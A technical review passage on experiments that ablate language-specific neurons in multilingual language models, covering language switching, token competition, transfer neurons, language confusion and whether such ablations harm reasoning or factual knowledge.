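Ablation can change the language of an answer as well as its quality. Tang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China), to imagine standing on the summit of Mount Everest and describe the feelings and the view. The unmodified model answered in Simplified Chinese. With its Simplified Chinese neurons zeroed, it began in Traditional characters, the older script that Taiwan and Hong Kong still use. It then repeated its first sentence in English and went back to Traditional characters. The second time it wrote the name of Everest, it replaced two of the five characters with the Latin letters "my" and "ma".

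The output that Tang and colleagues call "a chaotic mixture" is more orderly than it looks. The ablated model's first sentence is the same as the unmodified model's, but written in Traditional characters. Only three of the 17 characters differ, because the other 14 have the same form in Simplified and Traditional script.

Such output can go wrong in at least three ways. The model may switch languages, giving a sensible answer in the wrong one. It may mix languages or scripts within a sentence or even a word. Or it may lose fluency, producing repetition, broken spelling (which Verma and colleagues saw in Hindi) or gibberish, and this can happen without any change of language.

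Common tests don't distinguish these three cases well. Perplexity rises in all of them because each makes the correct next word less likely. A language detector that labels whole lines catches a switch but can miss a foreign word in the middle of a line.

### Competition between words with the same meaning

A language model picks each token by comparing scores. The last layer produces a vector $h$, every token $i$ in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector $e_i$, and the token's score $s_i$ is the dot product of the two. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

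$$s_i = h \cdot e_i, \qquad P(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

Every layer adds its output to the vector that becomes $h$, so a neuron that is active on French text can raise the scores of many French tokens at once. Ablating the neuron removes that increase. English and Spanish tokens then become more probable even if their scores stay the same, because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1.

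Suppose a model is writing French, and the next word should mean "water". Suppose also that ablating the neurons for French or English lowers the score of every word in that language by 2 points.

| Candidate | Score before ablation | Probability before ablation | French ablated | French and English ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *eau* (French) | 6.0 | 61% | 18% | 33% |
| *water* (English) | 5.0 | 22% | 50% | 12% |
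| *agua* (Spanish) | 4.5 | 14% | 30% | 54% |
| *vin* (French for "wine") | 3.0 | 3% | 1% | 2% |

Ablating the French neurons leaves the English word with the highest score, although its own score hasn't changed. Ablating the English neurons as well leaves the Spanish word with the highest score. The answer stays on topic each time because the top-scoring word is a translation of the right one. A French word with the wrong meaning gains no advantage, since it loses the same 2 points. The model would produce gibberish only if the damage disturbed the part of $h$ that carries the meaning, so that no word for water scored well.

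There is good evidence that translations of the same word compete closely. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, decoded the intermediate layers of several models on French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. Words that carry most of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English, and only later in the target language. An English candidate is therefore often available before the model has produced the French one.

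In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this competition more directly in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, without ablating anything. They gave it translation tasks that tend to trigger language errors and looked at positions where the candidates for sampling included a token in a different language from the previous token. A wrong-language token had the highest score 56.74% of the time, but a right-language token was in the top three 99.29% of the time. This means that when a wrong-language token ranked first, a right-language token was second or third in at least about 99% of cases.

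Some languages also have a built-in advantage. The score can be rewritten as

$$s_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos(h, e_i)$$

so a token with a longer output vector gets a higher score for the same angle to $h$, provided the cosine is positive. In Qwen3-8B, about 11% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the 5% of tokens with the longest vectors, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts. In one example, dividing the scores by vector length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. But Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out that length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, which both have many long vectors.

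The competition also seems to involve many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined a model producing antonyms in several languages and found many language-specific neurons throughout the network, but none that controls the output language by itself.

Tang and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token, so when a Chinese token and a token in another language have close scores, a small change can switch the output's language abruptly. They also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This may be why the name of Everest was intact the first time and garbled the second. The penalty can't be the whole cause of the switching, since the unmodified model answered in Chinese under the same settings.

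Competition between tokens is the best available explanation of the Everest answer, but nobody has confirmed it directly, since none of these studies reports the scores of rival tokens before and after a LAPE ablation.

### Which language takes over?

If languages compete in this way, suppressing the leading language should let a second take over, and suppressing the second as well should let a third take over. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 70 English questions from Vicuna. They suppressed the neurons of one widely used language after another, keeping the earlier ones suppressed, and recorded the language of the answers.

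| Languages suppressed | Languages that appeared |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| German, Russian and Arabic as well | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted after suppression. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, showed a similar pattern with a slightly different order. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the models have internal "fallback" mechanisms for choosing a language.

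However, setting the neurons to zero did not produce these results. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where no value between 0 and −2 was enough.

This matters because setting a neuron to −1 can reverse its effect instead of just removing it. If a neuron with a gate value of 0.8 adds 2 points to the score of an English word, setting the gate to zero takes away those 2 points. Setting it to −1 takes away 4.5, because the neuron now lowers the score by 2.5. SiLU, the gate function in both models, never goes below about −0.28. If the replacement applies to the gate value, as the paper's description suggests, −1 is more than three times as far below zero as the gate can normally go, and a gate value of −2.5 is about nine times as far.

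The failure with activations set to zero suggests that English output doesn't depend much on the neurons that LAPE labels English. Llama-3.1 has very few of them, at most 151 even in the widest selection. Most of the support for English words presumably comes from other neurons, and the English question also makes an English answer more likely.

The order in which other languages take over may also depend partly on the method. Spanish was among the first languages to appear, but once French was suppressed too, most answers were in Russian. This is probably because Romance languages share many neurons, so pushing the French ones to −1 also weakens Spanish and Italian. In that case, the result doesn't show that Russian would otherwise come next.

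Extreme values can make a model produce words from other languages for no obvious reason. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes raising Arabic features in a small Google model to at least three times their usual strength, which brought up German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words for "against" and "for". The comparison is loose because that experiment raised features instead of reversing neurons, but it shows why the fallback experiment needed a control with random neurons set to −1, which Gurgurov and colleagues don't report.

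Vector length doesn't explain the order either. In Llama-3.1, Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that 4.4% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among those with the longest vectors, compared with 1.3% of tokens in the group that includes Cyrillic and Arabic script. Yet Russian and Arabic appeared before Chinese.

The experiment shows that other languages emerge in a rough order when researchers suppress the leading ones strongly enough, but not that the model has a separate fallback mechanism. Lowering the top scores in any list far enough puts the next-highest score first. A better test would be to rank the translations of each word in the unmodified model and check whether that ranking predicts which language takes over.

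### Ablating transfer neurons

Competition at the output explains why an answer might switch language while staying on topic, but not why it might become gibberish. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue group neurons by the direction in which they move the model's internal representation, and intervening on each group causes somewhat different damage.

They first averaged the model's internal vectors over many sentences to find the centre of each language's region at each layer. They found the centre of a shared region by averaging the vectors of English sentences and their translations. They then scored each neuron by how much closer its contribution moves a sentence's vector to the relevant centre:

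$$\text{score}_j = \text{average of } \big[\cos(v + c_j,\; C) - \cos(v,\; C)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the vector just before the feed-forward part, $c_j$ is what neuron $j$ adds, and $C$ is the centre. Input-side transfer neurons, in layers 1 to 20, move the representation from a language's own region toward the shared one. Output-side transfer neurons, in layers 21 to 32, move it from the shared region into the region of the language the model is about to write.

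Tezuka and Inoue zeroed the top 1,000 neurons of each type, about 0.2% of the total, and had three models write emails, stories and short essays in Japanese, Korean, Italian and Dutch. They compared 50 texts per language with the unmodified models' output.

| Model | Input-side neurons ablated | Output-side neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Gibberish in every language | Often gibberish, but some on-topic answers in another language |
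| Mistral-7B | Less fluent, with repetition in Italian and fragments in Dutch | Less fluent, with occasional on-topic answers in another language |
| Aya Expanse-8B | Mostly coherent but less varied | Much repetition, with some answers in another language or a mixture |

With its output-side Japanese neurons ablated, LLaMA3-8B received a request in Japanese for an email apologising for a missed deadline and wrote a sensible apology in English. Mistral-7B answered an Italian request for a complaint about damaged goods with a suitable English email. Aya Expanse-8B answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese.

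These answers suggest that the model had produced the content of an answer but could no longer express it in the requested language. Damage on the input side acts earlier and may prevent the model from forming a usable representation of the question. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies unintended switching and draws a similar distinction between two interacting processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents meaning.

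Switching may also have followed output-side ablation because languages overlap less in their output-side neurons than in their input-side ones. In LLaMA3-8B, the output-side sets of two languages have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.51 for the input-side sets. Ablating the Japanese output-side neurons therefore leaves more of the other languages' output neurons intact, and these can still turn the meaning into words, whereas ablating the Japanese input-side neurons removes many that are necessary for every language.

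Another measurement supports this. Tezuka and Inoue used cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in direction, to compare the average internal vector for Japanese text before and after various ablations. At the last layer of LLaMA3-8B, ablating the Japanese output-side neurons reduced the similarity to 0.39, while ablating the Dutch ones reduced it only to 0.78. At layer 20, ablating the Japanese and Dutch input-side neurons changed the Japanese vector almost equally, with similarities of −0.02 and 0.05.

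But the two types of damage aren't clearly separate. Output-side ablation also produced gibberish in many of LLaMA3-8B's answers, and input-side ablation left Aya Expanse-8B mostly coherent. The writing test was also informal. Tezuka and Inoue judged the texts themselves, using machine translation for the three languages in which they aren't proficient. They don't report how many answers switched languages, and they ran no random control for this test, although they did for others.

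They also suggest that the model tends to switch to a language close to the original, as when it switched from Japanese to Chinese. Their example of a Japanese email that switched to English doesn't fit this pattern. The model might often switch to English regardless of the original language, because English is so common in training data.

One of Tezuka and Inoue's examples of mixing is ambiguous too. When Aya Expanse-8B answered a Korean question about overpopulation, it put words written in Chinese characters into Korean sentences. Tezuka and Inoue label these words Japanese, but Korean can also use Chinese characters. *OLA* (2026) found that unmodified models overuse this kind of double notation when a question mixes languages.

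### Language confusion without any ablation

Models also switch languages without any changes to their neurons. *OLA* describes answers to mixed Korean-English questions that contain words in Chinese or Cyrillic script that still fit the meaning. Leading commercial models of 2025 also did this occasionally. In the translation test of Zhang, Huang and colleagues, stray Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's answers and stray Latin letters in 0.67%.

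The most detailed study of the causes is *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025). It examines Llama3-8B, a 2024 chat model that often answers in English when the question is in another language. Across 15 languages, only 36.5% of the model's answers had every line in the right language. The figure was 73% for Spanish, 19% for Chinese and 8% for Hindi.

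Confusion points are the positions where the first token of an unwanted language appears. Replacing the wrong token at each one with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced raised the share of fully correct answers from 36.5% to 68.9%. For Chinese it rose from 19% to 57%, and for Vietnamese from 11% to 62%.

A single token can therefore have a large effect on the rest of the answer. An English word in the context makes more English likely, so one such word could lead the model to switch to English completely. This feedback isn't the only cause of language confusion, however, because nearly a third of the answers still contained a line in the wrong language after the replacement.

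Nie and colleagues also decoded the model's layers in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the ten most likely candidates in the early and middle layers, whether or not the answer later went wrong. In correct answers, the target language overtook English in the last few layers, but it failed to do so just before a confusion point. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-centric LLMs* (Nie, 2025), a talk on the same work, describes this as a late failure rather than a gradual drift.

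This resembles the effect of output-side ablation, since in both cases the representation doesn't move fully from the shared region into the target language. The causes are different, though. Multilingual tuning almost eliminates the confusion in Llama3-8B, so it probably arises because the original tuning did too little to favour the target language, not because any neurons are missing.

Nie and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by ablation, setting 100 neurons to zero for each language. They measured a neuron's importance by how much its contribution raises the log probability of the wrong token at a confusion point. They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to ablate. The table shows the average share of lines in the right language.

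| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Those most often important at confusion points | 35.8% |
| Those with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Those whose importance fell most after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |

Zeroing the 100 neurons that were most often important made no difference, so the effect depends on which influential neurons are zeroed. The best method's results varied widely by language, with Chinese rising from 24% to 89% but Korean only from 24% to 40%.

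Nie and colleagues' edit is roughly the reverse of a LAPE ablation. Tang and colleagues removed support for Chinese, so the model chose other candidates, while Nie and colleagues removed support for the unwanted token, usually English, so that the model would choose one in the requested language. After the edit, the number of target-language tokens among the ten highest-scoring candidates at the output rose from about two to 3.4, and their combined share of the probability rose from 24.5% to 36.8%. Turkish is an exception, because its share of the probability fell even though more of its lines were in the right language.

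### What did the edit cost?

Nie and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability. Accuracy at judging whether reviews are positive or negative went from 98.4% to 98.2%. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. The text also became slightly easier for another language model to predict, which they take as a sign of better fluency. (Repetitive or very simple text would also be easier to predict.)

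The small average fall on XNLI hides larger changes in individual languages:

| Language | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 46% | 37% |
| Russian | 37% | 30% |
| Arabic | 42% | 37% |
| Chinese | 51% | 46% |
| German | 54% | 54% |
| Hindi | 47% | 48% |
| French | 49% | 50% |
| Spanish | 46% | 50% |
| Turkish | 46% | 52% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so Vietnamese lost most of its advantage over guessing, and Russian fell below that level. Some of this could be noise, since Nie and colleagues give neither error bars nor the number of questions. The sentiment test doesn't resolve this, because it leaves out Vietnamese, Russian and Arabic and is so easy for the model that moderate damage probably wouldn't show. Nie and colleagues also don't report the edited model's performance in English, where removing support for English words would be most likely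 to do harm.

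## Does ablating language neurons damage reasoning and factual knowledge?

Ablating language neurons can lower a model's score on a reasoning test without damaging its reasoning. If a model gets a Chinese mathematics problem wrong after researchers ablate its Chinese neurons, it may have lost some of its ability to calculate, but it may also have misread the problem, or found the right answer and failed to write it in readable Chinese.

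Testing the ablated model in English helps separate damage to reasoning from damage to reading or writing Chinese. If languages share one reasoning ability and the ablation damaged it, English scores should fall too, whereas damage to Chinese alone should leave them mostly intact. Multiple-choice tests also help because researchers can score them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. A model that can no longer write Chinese can therefore still pass.

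Most of the evidence suggests that ablating language neurons damages a model's ability to read or write a language, rather than its ability to reason. The main sign that ablation can damage something languages share comes from experiments on attention neurons in the middle layers, which the usual LAPE ablations leave intact. Researchers have tested factual knowledge much less than reasoning.

### Understand, solve, generate

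Zhao and colleagues designed their ablations to test an account of how models answer non-English questions. In this account, the early layers interpret the question by converting it into something close to English. The middle layers solve the task, with the attention part reasoning in English and the feed-forward part supplying knowledge from many languages. The last layers translate the answer into the question's language.

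They tested this on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, which is a chat version of LLaMA-2. The models answered questions about a passage (XQuAD), solved school mathematics problems (MGSM), answered multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge (X-CSQA) and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles (XLSum).

Zhao and colleagues ablated one language's PLND neurons in one group of layers, then tested the model in that language and in English. The English scores therefore measure spillover. They did this for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, though some tests covered only three or four of these languages. Zhao and colleagues didn't test French without the Chinese neurons, or English without its own, so the results don't cover every combination of ablated and tested language.

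Later work partly supports their account. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of models trained to reason at length converges toward an English-centred pathway. The convergence is clearest in widely used languages and on problems the model solves. But the shared language need not be English. In a LLaMA model with extra training on Chinese, Zhao and colleagues found mostly Chinese in the middle layers, whatever the language of the question.

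### Reading comprehension

Ablating selected neurons in Vicuna's early layers lowered reading accuracy from 53.9% to 46.0% in the non-English languages, but only from 57.5% to 56.5% in English. Mistral's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 48.3% in the non-English languages and from 57.1% to 56.2% in English. Ablating random neurons in the same layers made almost no difference, and ablating the selected neurons in the last layers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

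Zhao and colleagues chose the layer boundaries partly to produce such a pattern, so it is weaker evidence of damage to reading than it appears. They tried several boundaries on the Chinese version of the same test and kept the ones where ablation lowered Chinese scores most and English scores least. In Vicuna, ablating neurons in the first eight layers lowered the Chinese score by 10.6 points, but stopping at the sixth layer lowered it by only 0.4.

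The Chinese result therefore partly reflects how the boundary was chosen. German is a fairer test because it played no role in that choice, and its accuracy still fell from 50.3% to 40.7%. Spanish accuracy fell by only about three points.

In the middle layers, by contrast, ablating language neurons lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 57.5% to 40.9% in English and from 53.9% to 38.6% in the other languages. Ablating the Spanish neurons lowered accuracy the most, to 29.5% in English and 28.6% in Spanish. The middle-layer neurons that PLND assigns to Spanish therefore matter about as much to Vicuna for reading English as for reading Spanish.

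### Mathematics and the random control

The mathematics results show the same contrast between locations. This table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons ablated | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 20.4% | 13.1% | 46.0% | 26.3% |
| Random, middle layers | −2.0 | −1.0 | −6.8 | −2.3 |
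| Selected, middle layers | −13.2 | −9.8 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Selected, early and last layers | −2.3 | −4.9 | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Selected, everywhere except middle-layer attention | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 |

Outside the middle layers, ablation hurt the other languages much more than English. The model could still do the arithmetic when the problem was in English, so in the other languages it probably misread the problem or failed to write a usable answer. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the model has to write out its work step by step, and a garbled step can ruin the steps after it.

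Zhao and colleagues take the losses in the middle layers as evidence that all the languages depend on the same English-centred reasoning. Vicuna's results are consistent with this. Even after subtracting the loss from switching off random neurons, its score falls by 11.2 points in English and 8.8 in the other languages.

In Mistral's middle layers, the damage looks specific to the target languages rather than shared, once the effect of ablating random neurons is subtracted. Ablating random neurons in these layers lowered English accuracy by 6.8 points, and ablating the selected neurons lowered it by only one point more. That difference is well within sampling error, because the test has 250 questions per language and a standard error of about three points at this level of accuracy. The French and Spanish sets did slightly less harm to English than the random set did. In the other languages,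 ablating the selected neurons reduced accuracy by 5.6 points more than ablating random ones.

Vicuna's mathematics score may have fallen because the ablation made the model worse at handling English text in general, rather than at reasoning. The same kind of ablation lowered its English reading score by more than 16 points, and answering a question about a passage takes little reasoning. Vicuna was also weak at mathematics before the ablation, solving only about a fifth of the English problems.

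### Attention and feed-forward neurons

For the everyday-knowledge questions, Zhao and colleagues ablated the selected attention and feed-forward neurons in the middle layers separately. In Vicuna, ablating the attention neurons lowered scores by 24.1 points in English and 9.2 in the other languages, while ablating the feed-forward neurons lowered them by 0.3 and 2.0. In Mistral, the attention ablation lowered scores by 10.1 points in English and 8.6 in the other languages, and the feed-forward ablation by 0.1 and 2.4.

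In the mathematics table, adding the middle layers' feed-forward neurons to an ablation of the early and last layers made little difference, so attention probably also accounted for most of the harm from ablating the middle layers.

In Vicuna, the attention ablation hurt English more than the language whose neurons Zhao and colleagues removed:

| Attention neurons ablated | English accuracy (57.8% before) | Target language, before and after |
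|---|---|---|
| German | 34.8% | 43.8% → 43.4% |
| French | 32.6% | 40.1% → 31.1% |
| Chinese | 32.6% | 43.2% → 28.9% |
| Spanish | 20.4% | 44.3% → 25.0% |
| Russian | 48.3% | 26.0% → 22.9% |

Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. English started further above that score than the other languages, which partly explains its larger drop, but it also lost a larger share of its advantage over guessing in every case except Russian. Without the Spanish neurons, it lost nearly all of that advantage.

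Calling these neurons language-specific would be misleading. PLND doesn't compare languages, and here it seems to have selected many neurons the model needs for English.

The German result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model solves every question in English. Without its "German" attention neurons, Vicuna answered 43.4% of the German questions correctly but only 34.8% of the English ones. If the German questions depended on a shared ability that the ablation had damaged, German accuracy should have fallen too. The model evidently still had the knowledge and could use it in German, so the ablation must have broken something about how it handles English questions. This is a single case, and it didn't recur in Mistral, where ablating the "German" neurons lowered accuracy by 7.7 points in German and about 11 in English.

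Zhao and colleagues interpret the feed-forward results as evidence that this part of the model stores knowledge from many languages. The losses fit that interpretation but are small, ranging in Vicuna from 0.4 points for Russian to 3.6 for Chinese. Most everyday knowledge therefore remains usable after these feed-forward ablations. The questions test common sense rather than facts such as dates or capital cities, so the results provide little evidence about factual recall.

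Models can also give wrong answers on this test for reasons other than missing knowledge. Mistral scored only 14.1% in Russian before any ablation, which is worse than guessing, so some of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

### Does 0.13% of neurons hold a language?

In this study's best-known result, ablating about 0.13% of neurons destroyed the models' ability to summarise. Vicuna's average score across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

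This shows that the neurons are important, but not that they're specific to a language. After ablating a language's neurons, Zhao and colleagues tested the model only in that language. They didn't test whether it could still write summaries in French without its Chinese neurons, or in English without either set. An ablation that ruined the model's writing in every language could produce the same scores.

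Ablating the full set of neurons for any one language probably does some damage to English performance, because each set includes the middle-layer attention neurons. Ablating those alone lowered Vicuna's score on the English knowledge questions by 24 points.

The score also doesn't show what went wrong. It measures how many words the summary shares, in order, with one written by a person, so an accurate English summary would score close to zero against a Chinese one. Zhao and colleagues say the models failed to produce "meaningful content", which suggests gibberish rather than a switch of language.

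Ablating the selected neurons only in the last layers, where the model supposedly turns its answer back into the target language, lowered the average score by just 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. The rest of the collapse must come from the early or middle layers, or from damage to several stages at once.

### Neurons shared with English

Zhao and colleagues repeated the mathematics test in Mistral with the shared neurons left intact, to check whether some of their neurons might serve general comprehension and reasoning instead of a language.

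| Neurons ablated | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| All the selected neurons | +0.2 | −8.0 |
| Only those not shared with English | −0.2 | −6.1 |
| Only those not shared by every language | −0.4 | −7.6 |

Leaving the shared neurons intact hardly changed the English score and only slightly reduced the damage to other languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons aren't general-purpose.

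However, all three ablations spared the middle layers' attention neurons, whose ablation had harmed English performance the most. The original version of this ablation had not reduced English performance, so there was no loss for sparing the shared neurons to reverse. A better test would ablate the middle-layer attention neurons, then repeat the ablation while sparing those shared with English. If English performance recovered, the shared neurons would be responsible for the loss.

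Even by their own count, the overlap between languages isn't negligible. Neurons common to every language make up 0.02% of the model, which is about 15% of a set that covers 0.13% of the model.

### Larger ablations in the feed-forward part

In the more recent *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) ablated many more neurons, but only in the feed-forward part of the model. They measured each neuron's average activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, ignoring its sign. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, because removing those damages everything. Then, for each kind of text, they selected the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in it.

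Zeroing these sets did very selective damage to text prediction. In Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the negative log-likelihood of Chinese text by 8.58 more than removing random neurons did, but that of English text by only 0.01 more. Armstrong and colleagues then gave the models 150 mathematics problems in English. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the random control, in percentage points:

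| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |

With only 150 problems, differences of up to about 10 points could easily be chance. The random ablation changed accuracy by between −8.0 and +5.3 points. So there's little sign that the Spanish neurons matter for English mathematics in any of the models, or that the Chinese neurons do in Qwen or Mistral. The code neurons clearly do matter, so the test can detect large enough damage to mathematical skill.

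The Chinese result in Llama is borderline. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the effect follows how much Chinese mathematics was in each model's training data, but they assume these amounts rather than measure them. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and had a large amount of Chinese in its training data, so on this explanation it should lose more than Llama, but it loses less.

This experiment is consistent with the feed-forward results of Zhao and colleagues. In both, removing feed-forward neurons specific to another language usually has little effect on English problem-solving, even when it ruins text prediction in that language. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test mathematics in Spanish or Chinese, so their results don't show whether a model without its Chinese neurons could still solve a problem written in Chinese.

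### Separating grammar from reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models use different neurons for language and for reasoning. The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in English, covering language (grammar, word forms and word categories), formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. It didn't compare one language with another, so its language neurons are not language-specific neurons in the sense of Tang and colleagues.

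The selection method uses pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A feed-forward neuron's score is

$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation on each version and the derivative estimates how strongly the model's preference for the right answer, $L$, depends on that activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the versions and also affects the answer. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model performed a different task.

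Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points on average, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5. Disrupting reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by about 0.4 points. Disrupting the neurons for formal reasoning had a less selective effect, lowering accuracy by 32.0 points within that domain and 3.0 elsewhere.

Part of this separation could come from how the neurons were disrupted. In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other version of the problem, rather than setting it to zero. A neuron that tracks English grammar probably has nearly the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so the swap would barely change it, even if the neuron were necessary for both sums.

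Zeroing avoids this difficulty. When Han and colleagues zeroed the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on the reasoning tasks. The gap is smaller but still substantial. The accuracy measure compares the probabilities of alternative continuations, so a damaged ability to write can't explain the losses or hide a skill the model still has.

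In one example, they also asked Qwen2.5-32B to write an answer explaining how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons zeroed, the model correctly said that the heated band would pull back more weakly and wouldn't fully return to its original length, but it made grammar and spelling errors, such as "entangment". With its physical-reasoning neurons zeroed instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

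This example illustrates the difference between losing a skill and losing the means to express it, but it's only one question. To make the effect visible, Han and colleagues zeroed the top 5% of neurons, 50 times as many as in the main experiment. The effects are less specific to a domain when that many neurons are changed. Replacing the activations of the top 5% across all four kinds of task lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points outside it.

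The method may also miss neurons that help the model read the prompt. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the prompt's last token, so a neuron that matters only while the model processes earlier words would get a low score. The finding that reasoning survives ablation is therefore stronger evidence about neurons that help choose grammatical words than about neurons that help the model understand the question.

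### Can removing language signals improve reasoning?

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, found that removing information about language itself from the middle layers made models reason better. This suggests that the damage does not come from losing that information.

They worked with directions in the model's internal vectors instead of neurons. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for questions in each of 11 languages, then found the directions along which these averages differ. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $M_s$, they removed them from a vector $h$:

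$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^{\top} h$$

The number $\lambda$ set how much of the language signal was removed in the middle layers, mainly at the last token of the question. The signal was put back in higher layers so that the model could still answer in the right language.

Average accuracy on school mathematics rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Every model also scored higher on a multilingual version of MMLU, a broad test of factual and academic knowledge. The average gain was about three points, and English scores often rose along with those in the other languages.

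The gains are modest, but they seem to exceed the variation between runs. Two tables in the paper give separate mathematics results for Qwen2.5-3B. The average rises from 56.4% to 58.5% in one and from 55.8% to 59.0% in the other. The main experiments lack a control that removes random directions, which would show whether any small disturbance of this kind helps.

When Zhao, Guo and colleagues instead removed the language signal in the top layers, the models' answers drifted away from the language of the question. The more of the signal they removed, the more often the models answered in English. So the signal is important for writing the answer but apparently not for the reasoning behind it.

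A neuron that carries a language signal can also do other work, such as identifying a particular word, and ablating the neuron removes both. Since models can reason at least as well without the language signal in their middle layers, the harm from ablating neurons there probably comes from losing that other work. The comparison is limited, though, because changing the vector at the last token of a question doesn't affect how the model processes the earlier tokens.

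### Korean neurons in the early layers

In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) focused on how models read Korean mathematics problems. They gave three models problems along with a student's wrong solution, cut off at the first mistake, and asked them to correct the mistake and reach the right answer. They selected Korean neurons with a version of PLND, then ablated 100 of them in either the early or the middle layers.

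| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, nothing ablated | 67.8% | 73.4% | 82.4% |
| Korean, nothing ablated | 34.7% | 39.3% | 68.6% |
| Korean, random neurons ablated | 34.6% | 39.0% | 74.0% |
| Korean, middle-layer Korean neurons ablated | 26.9% | 30.8% | 64.4% |
| Korean, early-layer Korean neurons ablated | 8.8% | 13.9% | 26.1% |

Ablating early-layer neurons did far more harm than ablating the same number in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut accuracy by about three-quarters. Kim and colleagues conclude that these early-layer neurons help the model handle Korean input, and caution against saying they "think in Korean".

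Kim and colleagues' results fit that explanation but don't rule out others. They didn't repeat the test in English with the same neurons ablated, so the early-layer set could include neurons that every language needs. The random neurons also seem to have come from the middle layers, and ablating any early-layer neurons could do more damage because every later layer depends on the early ones. Kim and colleagues also don't report how many of the failed answers were readable.

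*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* provides more direct evidence that this kind of ablation causes misreading. In an unmodified model, an English sentence and its translation have more similar internal vectors in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences. When Tezuka and Inoue ablated the top 1,000 input-side transfer neurons, this difference shrank sharply. Ablating 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The ablated model could no longer represent a sentence according to its meaning, so later layers would receive a misread input even if the model's reasoning were intact. The effect was weaker for Dutch and Italian than for Japanese and Korean, probably because Dutch and Italian start out closer to English.

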